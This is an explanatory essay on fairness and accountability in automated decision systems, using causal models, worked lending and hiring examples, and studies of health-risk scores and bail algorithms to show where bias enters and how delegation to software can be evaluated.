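# Fairness and accountability when decisions are delegated to automated systems: a causal analysis

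## Delegated decisions and the causal models used to study them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to make it. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, employers to screen job applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems learn from records of past decisions and their results. The records come from societies where race and sex have shaped people's schooling, pay and housing, so the software can repeat past discrimination in new decisions or make it worse. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the software never receives anyone's race as an input.

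Researchers call the study of this problem algorithmic fairness. Much of the work compares statistics between groups, such as approval rates or error rates, while another branch studies causes. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe the causal approach as replacing the question of whether a decision is discriminatory with the question of whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Causes matter because a gap between groups can arise in ways that courts, and most people, judge very differently. For example, two banks may have the same gap in approvals, one because it marks down Black applicants for being Black, and the other because it requires the same income of everyone in a city where Black residents earn less.

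### How much of the decision the software makes

Delegation means handing software all or part of a decision that a person used to make. The simplest test of how much an organisation has delegated is what happens when the responsible person does nothing. If the software only advises, for example by showing a loan officer a score, the applicant gets no answer until the officer gives one. If the software decides by default, its answer takes effect unless someone intervenes. If it decides alone, nobody can intervene before the answer reaches the applicant, though a manager may still set the targets and review the monthly totals. Practitioners describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the terms in roughly this way.

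*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the default arrangement causally, as one in which the process always produces a decision if left alone, but a person could prevent, modify or override it. Under this definition, when a supervisor watches and could object but doesn't, the watching makes no causal difference to the decision unless the procedure requires the supervisor's consent.

Automated advice can also become the decision in practice. According to researchers quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), people who lack the time, context or skill to judge a case often "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared, and some follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. This deference is usually called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated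 recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present.

Lawmakers and courts have had to decide how much weight to give the formal division of labour between people and automated systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it, and requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as the decision, although a bank had formally made it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a finding of fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

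### Prediction and decision

A lender might buy a scoring system from a software company. For each application, the system returns a prediction in the form of an estimated probability p that the applicant will repay. A loan officer makes the final decision after talking to the applicant. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, criticize much of the fairness literature for conflating prediction and decision, and they show what lies between the two.

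Let α be the bank's profit on a loan that the borrower repays, β its loss on a default, and γ what it would earn by putting the money into some other business. Lending brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average. Not lending brings in γ. A bank that wants the larger sum therefore lends when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose a good loan earns 10, a default costs 40, and the money has no other use. The lender then maximises expected profit by lending to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying exceeds 40/50, or 80 per cent, which is the kind of rule that *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) uses as its example. If the money could instead earn 2 in another line of business, the threshold rises to 84 per cent. The predictions are the same, but everyone between 80 and 84 per cent loses their loan, and if a larger share of Black than of white applicants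 falls in that band, the racial gap in approvals widens.

Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that only the use of a prediction model, not the model itself, can be the reason for unfairness. They therefore distinguish the "prediction-modeler", who owes the bank a sound estimate and the information needed to use it fairly, from the "decision-maker", who picks the threshold and the standard of fairness. This distinction is useful because the two often work for different companies, but the conclusion is more doubtful. If a bank follows the score almost every time, as in the SCHUFA case, the software company's modelling choices affect the applicant almost directly. Some philosophers also hold that one person can wrong another merely by what they believe about them, a view the paper mentions but sets aside.

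### The lender as a causal model

Five variables are enough to describe this lender. A is the applicant's race, 1 for white and 0 for Black. Z is the postcode, 1 for an affluent district and 0 for any other. W is income in thousands of dollars. D is the decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and Y is later repayment. X stands for all the observed features of an applicant.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors, together with a probability distribution over those factors. The background factors, written U, cover whatever else makes one applicant differ from another. With invented numbers, the core of the lender's model could be:

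W = 30 + 10Z + 6A + U_W

S = W + 5Z

D = 1 if S + U_D ≥ 50, and 0 otherwise

Income, in thousands of dollars, starts at 30. Living in the affluent district adds 10, and being white adds 6, for example because local employers pay white workers more. U_W covers talent, luck and other influences on income, and averages zero. S is the purchased score, with one point for each thousand dollars of income and five for a good postcode. After the interview, the officer adjusts the score by U_D, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5. Applicants get the loan if their adjusted score is at least 50. Those with S below 45 are always refused and those with S of 55 or more always get the loan, so the officer's final call makes no difference for them. Repayment depends on getting a loan, on income, and on its own background factor.

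A causal graph represents such a model without its numbers, with an arrow from each variable to those it may directly influence. In the lender's graph, arrows run from race and postcode to income, and from race, postcode and income to the decision. Income and the decision each have an arrow to repayment. A two-headed arrow joins race and postcode because they share causes outside the model, such as a history of segregated housing.

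The arrow from race to the decision means only that race may influence the decision, so it is consistent with an equation for D that doesn't contain A. The stronger assumptions are in the arrows an analyst leaves out, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) stresses. This graph has no arrow from postcode to repayment, so it assumes that borrowers with the same income repay equally often wherever they live, which could easily be wrong.

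Income is a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute influences the decision. Postcode is a confounder because it is associated with race but not caused by it, and it also influences the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim also list postcode among the confounders in the standard fairness model, their template for sorting variables into these groups. That classification is debatable, because if estate agents steer Black buyers away from the affluent district, an applicant's race is one cause of their postcode, and postcode is a mediator.

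An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. The notation do(A = 1) means that race is set to white for everyone in the model. Setting a value differs from observing one. Suppose that 70 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants live in the affluent district. Average income is then 43 among white applicants and 33 among Black applicants, a gap of 10. Intervening on race leaves everybody's postcode where it was, and the gap shrinks to 6. The other 4 came with the address. (What it could mean to "set" a person's race is a dispute of its own; Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call such interventions notoriously hard to conceptualise.)

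A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a given decision. In lending, Y(1) is whether an applicant would repay if the lender made the loan, and Y(0) is whether they would repay without one, which is trivially zero. The lender learns Y(1) only for the people it approves. Many authors also use "potential outcome" for what would happen if a person's race or sex were different, but the word "counterfactual" covers that case. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person had one thing been different.

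### One counterfactual, worked through

Suppose the lender turned down a Black applicant from the affluent district who earns $42,000. Computing whether she would have got the loan had she been white takes three steps.

The first step is to infer her background factors from what the lender knows. Her income equation is 42 = 30 + 10 + 0 + U_W, so U_W = 2. Her score was 42 + 5 = 47. Since she didn't get the loan, the officer's adjustment must have been below 3, which leaves U_D between −5 and 3.

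Next, we set the attribute A to 1 and keep everything that race doesn't cause: her postcode, her U_W of 2, and the range for U_D.

We then recompute her income as 30 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 48 and her score as 53. She gets the loan if the officer takes off no more than three points (U_D ≥ −3). This holds for six of the eight points over which U_D could lie, so there is a 75 per cent chance that she would have got the loan. If the file recorded the officer's actual adjustment, the answer would be a yes or no.

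A cruder test, which changes the race on her form but leaves her income at 42, gives a different result. Her score stays at 47 and the lender still refuses her. This test detects only a direct use of race in the decision, while the full counterfactual also includes the 6,000 dollars that her local employers' pay practices cost her. Whether a lender should answer only for the direct use of race or also for the effect of those pay practices is a moral and legal question, and much of the later argument in this field depends on the answer.

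The full computation also assumes that she would have had the same U_W if she had been a white woman, which nobody can check. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that different structural equations can agree on the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about individual counterfactuals. They defend the method anyway because it requires analysts to state their assumptions explicitly, so others can challenge them.

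### The statistical criteria

The older approach needs no graph. Demographic parity holds when the lender approves the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0).

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, holds when the lender approves the same share of each group among those who would repay, and also among those who would default:

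P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) for both values of y.

Calibration holds when applicants with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) for every score s.

For a lender, the Y in the last two formulas must be Y(1), which the lender never sees for the people it refuses.

Benger and Ligett note in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that equalized odds and calibration are incompatible for yes-or-no classifiers outside trivial cases. Suppose a lender assesses two groups of 100 people, with 80 who would repay in the first group and 50 in the second. In each group it approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, so equalized odds holds. In the first group the lender approves 72 people who would repay and 4 who would not, so 95 per cent of its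 approved borrowers repay. In the second it approves 45 and 10, so only 82 per cent repay, and calibration fails because approval implies a different chance of repayment in each group. According to Loftus and colleagues, the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, took this form. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalized odds, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated.

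### Same data, different causes

Choosing among these criteria would leave a deeper problem unsolved, because they all depend only on the data, and different processes can produce the same data.

Plečko and Bareinboim give an easy case based on the dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. In the first of two models, admissions staff ignore sex, but men are 20 points more likely than women to apply to science departments, which admit applicants at a rate 70 points higher than other departments. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.7 gives the 14-point gap. In the second model, the choice of department doesn't affect admission, and staff favour men by 14 points. Both models produce the same overall gap, but more data would help here, because an analyst who compared men and women within each department would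 find a gap only in the second.

More data on race, repayment and score can't always show whether a lender is profiling by race. Hardt, Price and Srebro built two worlds that no test on these three variables can tell apart. Race a and repayment y each take the value −1 or 1. In the first world, race directly affects the chance of repayment, with log-odds of 2a, and the lender sees a record of financial activity equal to y plus random noise. The most accurate score is that record plus a, so the lender is profiling by race. In the second world, race affects wealth, wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and the most accurate score is wealth.

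The two match because race cancels out of the arithmetic. In the profiling world, an applicant of race a with score s starts from log-odds of 2a, and the financial record, which is s − a, adds 2(s − a), for a total of 2s. In the wealth world, the log-odds of repayment at wealth s are 2s by construction, and Hardt, Price and Srebro chose the spread of wealth in each group to match the spread of scores in the profiling world. Any table an auditor could make from race, repayment and score is therefore the same in both worlds.

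Both scores violate equalized odds, and subtracting *a* from either one corrects this. The subtraction removes race from the score in the profiling world but adds it in the wealth world, where the lender then satisfies equalized odds by treating people of equal wealth differently by race.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of race, features and outcome can establish in general whether the most accurate predictor picks up the influence of race by an illegitimate route. This holds even if everyone agrees on which variables may legitimately transmit that influence. The result requires a failure of faithfulness, the assumption that an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the causal graph and not a numerical coincidence. Where faithfulness holds, the data can sometimes settle the question. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that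 these coincidences, which violate faithfulness, arise naturally when people design predictors.

It is even harder to tell what decided an individual case, as a small model from Loftus and colleagues shows. In the model, half the applicants of each race have a hidden trait. Applicants with the trait get a loan if they are white and are refused if they are Black, and the reverse holds for applicants without it. Half of each group gets a loan, and the rates would be the same if an experimenter could assign race at random, yet race decides every application. A lender who tossed a coin for each applicant would produce the same rates without race deciding any application. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, by which it is almost never possible to recover counterfactuals from observational data alone, however much there is. Recovering them requires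 something from outside the data, such as knowledge of how employers set wages or how families came to live where they do, and the conclusions are only as good as that knowledge.

### The legal terms

American discrimination law has its own terms for these distinctions. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Business necessity is the defence that a practice with unequal effects serves a legitimate business need.

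All three appear in the lender's graph. An officer who marks down Black applicants commits disparate treatment, which the graph shows as the arrow from race to the decision. The rule awarding five points for a good postcode is neutral on its face, but on the figures above it adds an average of 3.5 points to white applicants' scores and 1.5 to Black applicants' scores, a gap that could support a disparate-impact claim. The lender would presumably answer that postcode helps to predict default. That answer is weak on the graph as drawn, which has no arrow from postcode to repayment, because postcode does not improve the prediction once the lender knows an applicant's income. If the graph did include that arrow, the defence may well succeed.

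## Where unequal treatment enters an automated decision

The lender's five points for a good postcode came from a choice somebody made while building the score. The builders of every such system have to choose what to predict, which past cases to learn from, which facts about a person to use, and what score is high enough. Each choice can introduce or widen a gap between groups.

### The target

The target is the quantity a model learns to predict. Often the quantity an organisation cares about isn't in its records. For example, a hospital wants to know who will be seriously ill next year, but an insurance database has a column for spending and none for future illness.

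*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the effects of using spending instead. US health systems used the commercial software in the study to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were put forward automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider those above the 55th. The software predicted a year's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without data on patients' race.

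The study used scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The score was roughly calibrated if Y means cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But it was badly miscalibrated if Y means health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

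Spending and illness diverge because spending also depends on other things. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. The reasons may include transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and prejudice among doctors. In a causal graph, a path runs from race to cost without passing through illness. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce the effect of that path, so improving its accuracy on the same target would not help.

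Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the target mattered by training three new models in the same way, again without race as an input, and comparing the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
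| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The study's most quoted result is a larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, in the Black share of patients selected automatically. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its prediction, so the table is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

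Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The software's maker confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to have the software predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent.

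That repair did not spread through the industry. Obermeyer told a US Senate committee in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers still sold cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, summarised by the University of Minnesota, 61 per cent checked their models for accuracy but only 44 per cent for bias.

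*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for this check that can identify the least biased of several targets, including cost, from only about 1,000 patient records. A 2024 federal rule also gives a legal reason to check, because it forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule covers triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A court voided parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but HHS (2026) describes that ruling as directed at the regulation's expanded definition of sex discrimination.

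### The training data

A sensible target is of limited use if the training examples record biased judgements. The hiring company pymetrics asked job applicants to play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics took at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role and trained a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model therefore favoured applicants who played like the client's current employees. If managers had favoured a certain kind of person for reasons unrelated to the work, the model could learn that preference.

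Records can also be wrong or missing more often for one group. Police record more crime where they look harder. Lenders have no repayment records for the people they refused, a problem known as selective labels. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a fair system therefore can't take its standard of correctness from the data alone, because the data come from the world as it is and the standard has to describe a world without the past bias. Somebody has to specify that world, and Plečko and Bareinboim concede that it is unclear how.

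### Proxies

Deleting race from the inputs often fails to prevent unequal treatment because other features, called proxies, carry information about race.

Suppose the lender's officers used to take 10 points off every Black applicant's score, and a developer trains a model on those old scores with race removed. Assume the two groups are equally large and postcode is the only input that correlates with race. In the affluent district 30 per cent of applicants are Black, so the average penalty there was 3 points. Elsewhere 70 per cent are Black, so the average was 7. Without race as an input, the model fits the old scores best by taking 3 points off everyone in the affluent district and 7 off everyone else. Black applicants now lose 5.8 points on average and white applicants lose 4.2.

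Deleting race has cut the gap from 10 points to 1.6, but white residents of the poorer districts are now disadvantaged by a prejudice that was never aimed at them. The gap widens again as the developer adds features. With a first name, a school and a shopping history, the model could identify most of the Black applicants, and the gap would rise back towards 10.

An input can act as a proxy for a protected trait even when it has no obvious connection to that trait. The pymetrics games involved no names, addresses or schools, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions. Under the usual American test, which they applied, this means that the model recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, and that the difference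 was statistically significant. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, so their figures don't show how much of the gap an employer could defend as a business necessity.

Removing race from a model sometimes worsens racial disparities. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) concerns a disease-risk model that used family history, which the data under-reported to different degrees by race. The race-blind version underestimated Black participants' risk. Including race raised their share of the highest-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent, so more of them would be screened if the score decided who gets screening. Some formal fairness rules ban proxies, and such a ban would have to distinguish this use of race from the old loan officers' use of it.

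### The cut-off

A very small gap between groups' scores can become a very large gap in decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose managers hired 49 per cent of women who applied and 51 per cent of men. A model that uses only an applicant's sex to estimate the chance of being hired will give every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

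The cut-off matches the managers' decisions only slightly more often than a lottery would. It matches them 51 per cent of the time. A lottery that gave each woman a 49 per cent chance and each man a 51 per cent chance would match them 50 per cent of the time and keep the gap at 2 points.

To measure what the cut-off adds, Plečko and Bareinboim define the margin complement, the difference between the decision and the score:

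M = D − S, where D = 1 if S ≥ t and 0 otherwise.

Here t is the cut-off. M is −0.49 for every woman and +0.49 for every man, so M accounts for 98 points of the 100-point gap in D, and S for the other 2.

Scores usually vary within each group, and the effect is then milder. Adapting another of their examples, let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let W be a qualifications score spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.1 to 1.1 among men. The estimated chance of being hired is

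S = 0.1 + 0.02A + 0.5W.

The average score is 0.35 for women and 0.42 for men, a gap of 7 points. Two of these points come directly from sex and five from qualifications. With a cut-off of 0.5, a woman needs W of at least 0.8, which 20 per cent of women have. A man needs at least 0.76, which 34 per cent of men have. The gap in decisions is therefore 14 points, with 4 coming directly from sex and 10 from qualifications, so the cut-off doubles both parts of the gap.

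Plečko and Bareinboim prove that such a split is always possible, with a third part for confounders. They also prove that if their standard fairness model holds and the score is the best possible estimate, race or sex affects the score along each route exactly as much as it affects the real outcome. Any further disparity in the decision comes from the cut-off. A cut-off can also narrow a gap. If every woman scored 0.6 and every man 0.9, a cut-off of 0.5 would admit everyone.

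They therefore propose two versions of business necessity, neither of which is existing law. Suppose a court accepts qualifications as a legitimate reason for a gap. Under "weak" necessity, the employer may pass on the 5 points already present in the outcome, but the cut-off may add nothing. Under "strong" necessity, all 10 points are acceptable. The weak version would be awkward to follow, because an employer with few vacancies has to set a cut-off, and cancelling its effect means rejecting some people who score higher than others it hires.

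The assumption that the score is the best possible one matters in practice. Plečko and Bareinboim tested COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, and found that race had a direct effect on its predictions but no statistically detectable direct effect on reoffending. The score had therefore introduced some of the disparity. The 50 per cent cut-off then widened the gaps that ran through mediators and confounders.

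### One rule, many decisions

Human decision-makers also have targets, habits and cut-offs, but these vary from person to person, and a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants that officer handles. Software applies one rule to everybody, so a mistake in the rule affects every case, and the people using the software may not notice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes how hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for detecting sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside test on 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard to notice an error rate that only shows up across many patients.

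In hiring, one company's rule can also apply at many employers. More than 90 per cent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to a figure Bommasani and colleagues cite, and many buy them from the same few suppliers. The software company Workday told a court in November 2026 that more than 11,500 organisations use its products (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), though each customer decides whether to switch on the AI features at issue.

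Bommasani and colleagues studied the effects of this concentration using pymetrics data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor result could affect applications to several firms. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and found that repeated rejections were no more common than chance predicts. The contrast between the two studies probably overstates the effect of sharing a supplier. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers may reject the same people even without a shared supplier, but the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing.

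Whether shared hiring software shuts more people out of work is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number end up unemployed however firms choose, because a firm whose preferred candidates have gone elsewhere moves down its list. This answers the fear of mass exclusion well, but discrimination depends on who ends up at the bottom of firms' lists. The paper accepts that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many are to be biased against it at the same time, but replies that separate methods can exclude the group in other ways.

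### Finding and correcting the fault

The same uniformity makes a faulty rule easier to study than a faulty manager. Researchers can run software again on last year's applicants, but they can't ask a manager to judge those people again as if she had never met them. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited people to jobs that similar applicants had sought, a person had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

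Correction can also be quicker. Changing the hospital software's target removed most of its measured bias, while the doctors who reviewed its scores had barely changed the result. Obermeyer argues that regulators can test such systems without seeing the code, by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group.

Detecting unequal treatment depends on someone having the data and asking the right question of it. Researchers at pymetrics tested its recommendations by pooling all applications, and found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny. In the pooled data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, well within the four-fifths rule. Adverse impact appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, and more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for positions where it occurred. New York City's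 law on hiring algorithms does not specify whether to pool applications or test each position, and employers have some discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

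## Comparing the automated decision with the human one it replaces

An employer that finds its hiring software disadvantages Black applicants still has to decide what to use instead. Having managers make the decisions again will help only if they were fairer or made fewer mistakes, and the employer can't tell that from the software's record alone. It needs to know what would have happened to the same applicants if managers had made the decisions.

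Much of the research on this comparison concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. The judge's unusually narrow legal task is to release most people while limiting misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or getting arrested again. Many courts also assign judges to cases roughly at random, which is very useful for this research. Let D = 1 mean that the defendant goes home and Y = 1 mean misconduct, so here a high Y is bad.

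Delegation is an intervention on how the decision gets made. Every defendant has three potential decisions. D_H is the one the judge would make alone, D_HM is the one the judge would make after seeing a machine's recommendation, and D_M is the recommendation itself, carried out without a judge. Full delegation replaces D_H with D_M, and its effect on misconduct is the average of Y(D_M) − Y(D_H). That difference is zero for any defendant on whom judge and machine agree, so the whole effect comes from the disagreements. In some of those cases, nobody knows what the defendant would have done under the decision that wasn't carried out.

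### The missing outcomes

A judge has 100 defendants whose files are identical. She releases 50 of them, and 5 reoffend. Releasing everyone would have led to a reoffending rate of 5 per cent if none of the 50 she jailed would have reoffended, and 55 per cent if all of them would have. Her records are consistent with any rate in that range. This is the problem of selective labels, which lenders also face with the applicants they refuse.

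The 10 per cent reoffending rate among the released defendants would be a reasonable estimate for the jailed ones if the judge had chosen at random whom to release. But she met the defendants and saw things that aren't in their files. Suppose that 50 of the 100 defendants had a relative in the courtroom who offered them a place to stay. She released those 50, of whom 5 reoffended, and jailed the other 50, of whom 20 would have reoffended if released. The true rate for all 100 is then 25 per cent. A model trained on the released defendants will still give all 100 the same 10 per cent risk, because it has only the files. A court that releases everyone on the basis of those scores will expect 10 reoffenders and get 25.

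In causal terms, the relative in the courtroom is one of the background factors U and influences both the decision and what the defendant would do if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a causal framework for such problems, warns that many predictive methods wrongly treat past decisions and outcomes as statistically independent. More advanced statistics can't simply remove this difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that release is unrelated to risk among people with the same file, and that people with any kind of file have some chance of release. When the judge sees more than the file, the paper offers a range of possible answers, and only for some ways of scoring errors.

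### Lenient and strict judges

Suppose a second judge in the same courthouse is randomly assigned another 100 defendants from the same pool. He releases 90, and 19 reoffend. Only the outcomes of the 10 he detains are unknown, so the reoffending rate if everyone were released lies between 19 and 29 per cent. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the same range applies to the first judge's defendants, give or take sampling error. This narrows the range for them from 50 percentage points to 10.

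Researchers can narrow the range further by extrapolating. Among released defendants, the reoffending rate was 10 per cent for the judge who released half and 21 per cent for the judge who released nine-tenths. A straight line through those two points gives a rate of about 24 per cent if everyone is released. That is close to the true 25 per cent in this invented courthouse, but the data don't guarantee that the line will be accurate. If the lenient judge had jailed only the ten most obviously dangerous people, the true rate would rise more steeply as the last defendants were released, and the line would underestimate it.

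*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, which is a source of variation in the decision that has no other connection to the outcome. This requires that judges differ in how readily they release people with similar files, that the assignment is unrelated to anything unrecorded about the defendant, and that the judge affects the outcome only through the decision. The paper regards the last condition as automatic because, in its model, the recorded outcome depends only on the decision and what the person would do. But real judges can also order drug tests or monitoring, and if lenient judges order more of these, the people they release may behave better as a result.

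### An algorithm against New York's judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in leniency between judges to compare an algorithm with the bail judges of New York City. For example, two judges might see comparable groups of 100 defendants with varied files, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk and selects the riskiest 10, whom it would jail. That leaves 80, the same number as the stricter judge released, and the court knows how all of them behaved because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them reoffended than of the stricter judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra 10 to jail better than the stricter judge did.

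In one of their policy simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They also reported that a court could make these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results were a strong argument for delegation, and later research on bail has often started from them.

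The two-judge comparison is more reliable than the simulation, but it tests only the effect of jailing people whom a lenient judge had released. Cutting jailing by two-fifths means releasing people whom judges had jailed, and predicting their behaviour requires assumptions about how they resemble others. The simulation also assumes that nothing else changes. Because it uses old court records, it can't capture whether prosecutors or defence lawyers would act differently once a machine was deciding. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm doesn't account for, such as preventing violent crime in particular, and Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by looking at separate categories of crime.

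Judges also differ in the mistakes they make. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, other judges may make such errors too, but the estimate suggests that a court might gain more by delegating some judges' decisions than others'.

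### Racial gaps among equally risky defendants

Comparing the fairness of judges and machines requires the same missing outcomes. New York City judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the data that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, analysed. They define discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. With A = 1 for white defendants and 0 for Black ones, the gap among people of type y is

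Δ_y = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y(1) = y) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y(1) = y).

The overall measure averages the two gaps,

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_0 + μΔ_1,

where μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Equalized odds would make both gaps zero.

The raw gap can mislead because the groups differ in average risk. The economists estimate that 34.6 per cent of white defendants and 43.6 per cent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. A judge who released 90 per cent of those who would behave and 50 per cent of those who wouldn't, whatever their race, would not discriminate by the measure above. She would still release about 76 per cent of white defendants and 73 per cent of Black defendants.

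To estimate those two averages, Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from judges with high release rates towards a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. They took the other figures, how many defendants each judge released and how many of those committed misconduct, from the judge's own records. Suppose a judge releases 76 of 100 white defendants, and 17 of the 76 commit misconduct. Suppose also that about 35 of the 100 would commit misconduct if all were released. The judge then released about 17 of the 35 risky defendants and 59 of the 65 safe ones. Repeating the calculation for Black defendants makes it possible to compare how often the judge releases risky and safe defendants of each race, without identifying which jailed defendants were risky.

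The sample covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained between equally risky Black and white defendants, and 87 per cent of judges contributed to the disparity in one direction or the other. Adjusting for criminal history and type of crime would reduce the 4.2 points by 0.7. Arnold and colleagues consider that adjustment a mistake for their purpose because it can hide discrimination. If police discrimination gives Black defendants longer records than equally risky white defendants, a judge who relies on those records passes the discrimination on, and adjusting for the records removes that effect from the estimate.

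Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same approach to an algorithm. They trained a model on released defendants, without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs, and set its cut-off to release 73 per cent of defendants, the city's actual rate. The model's recommended release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for equally risky Black defendants. A simpler model produced a gap of 6.7 points.

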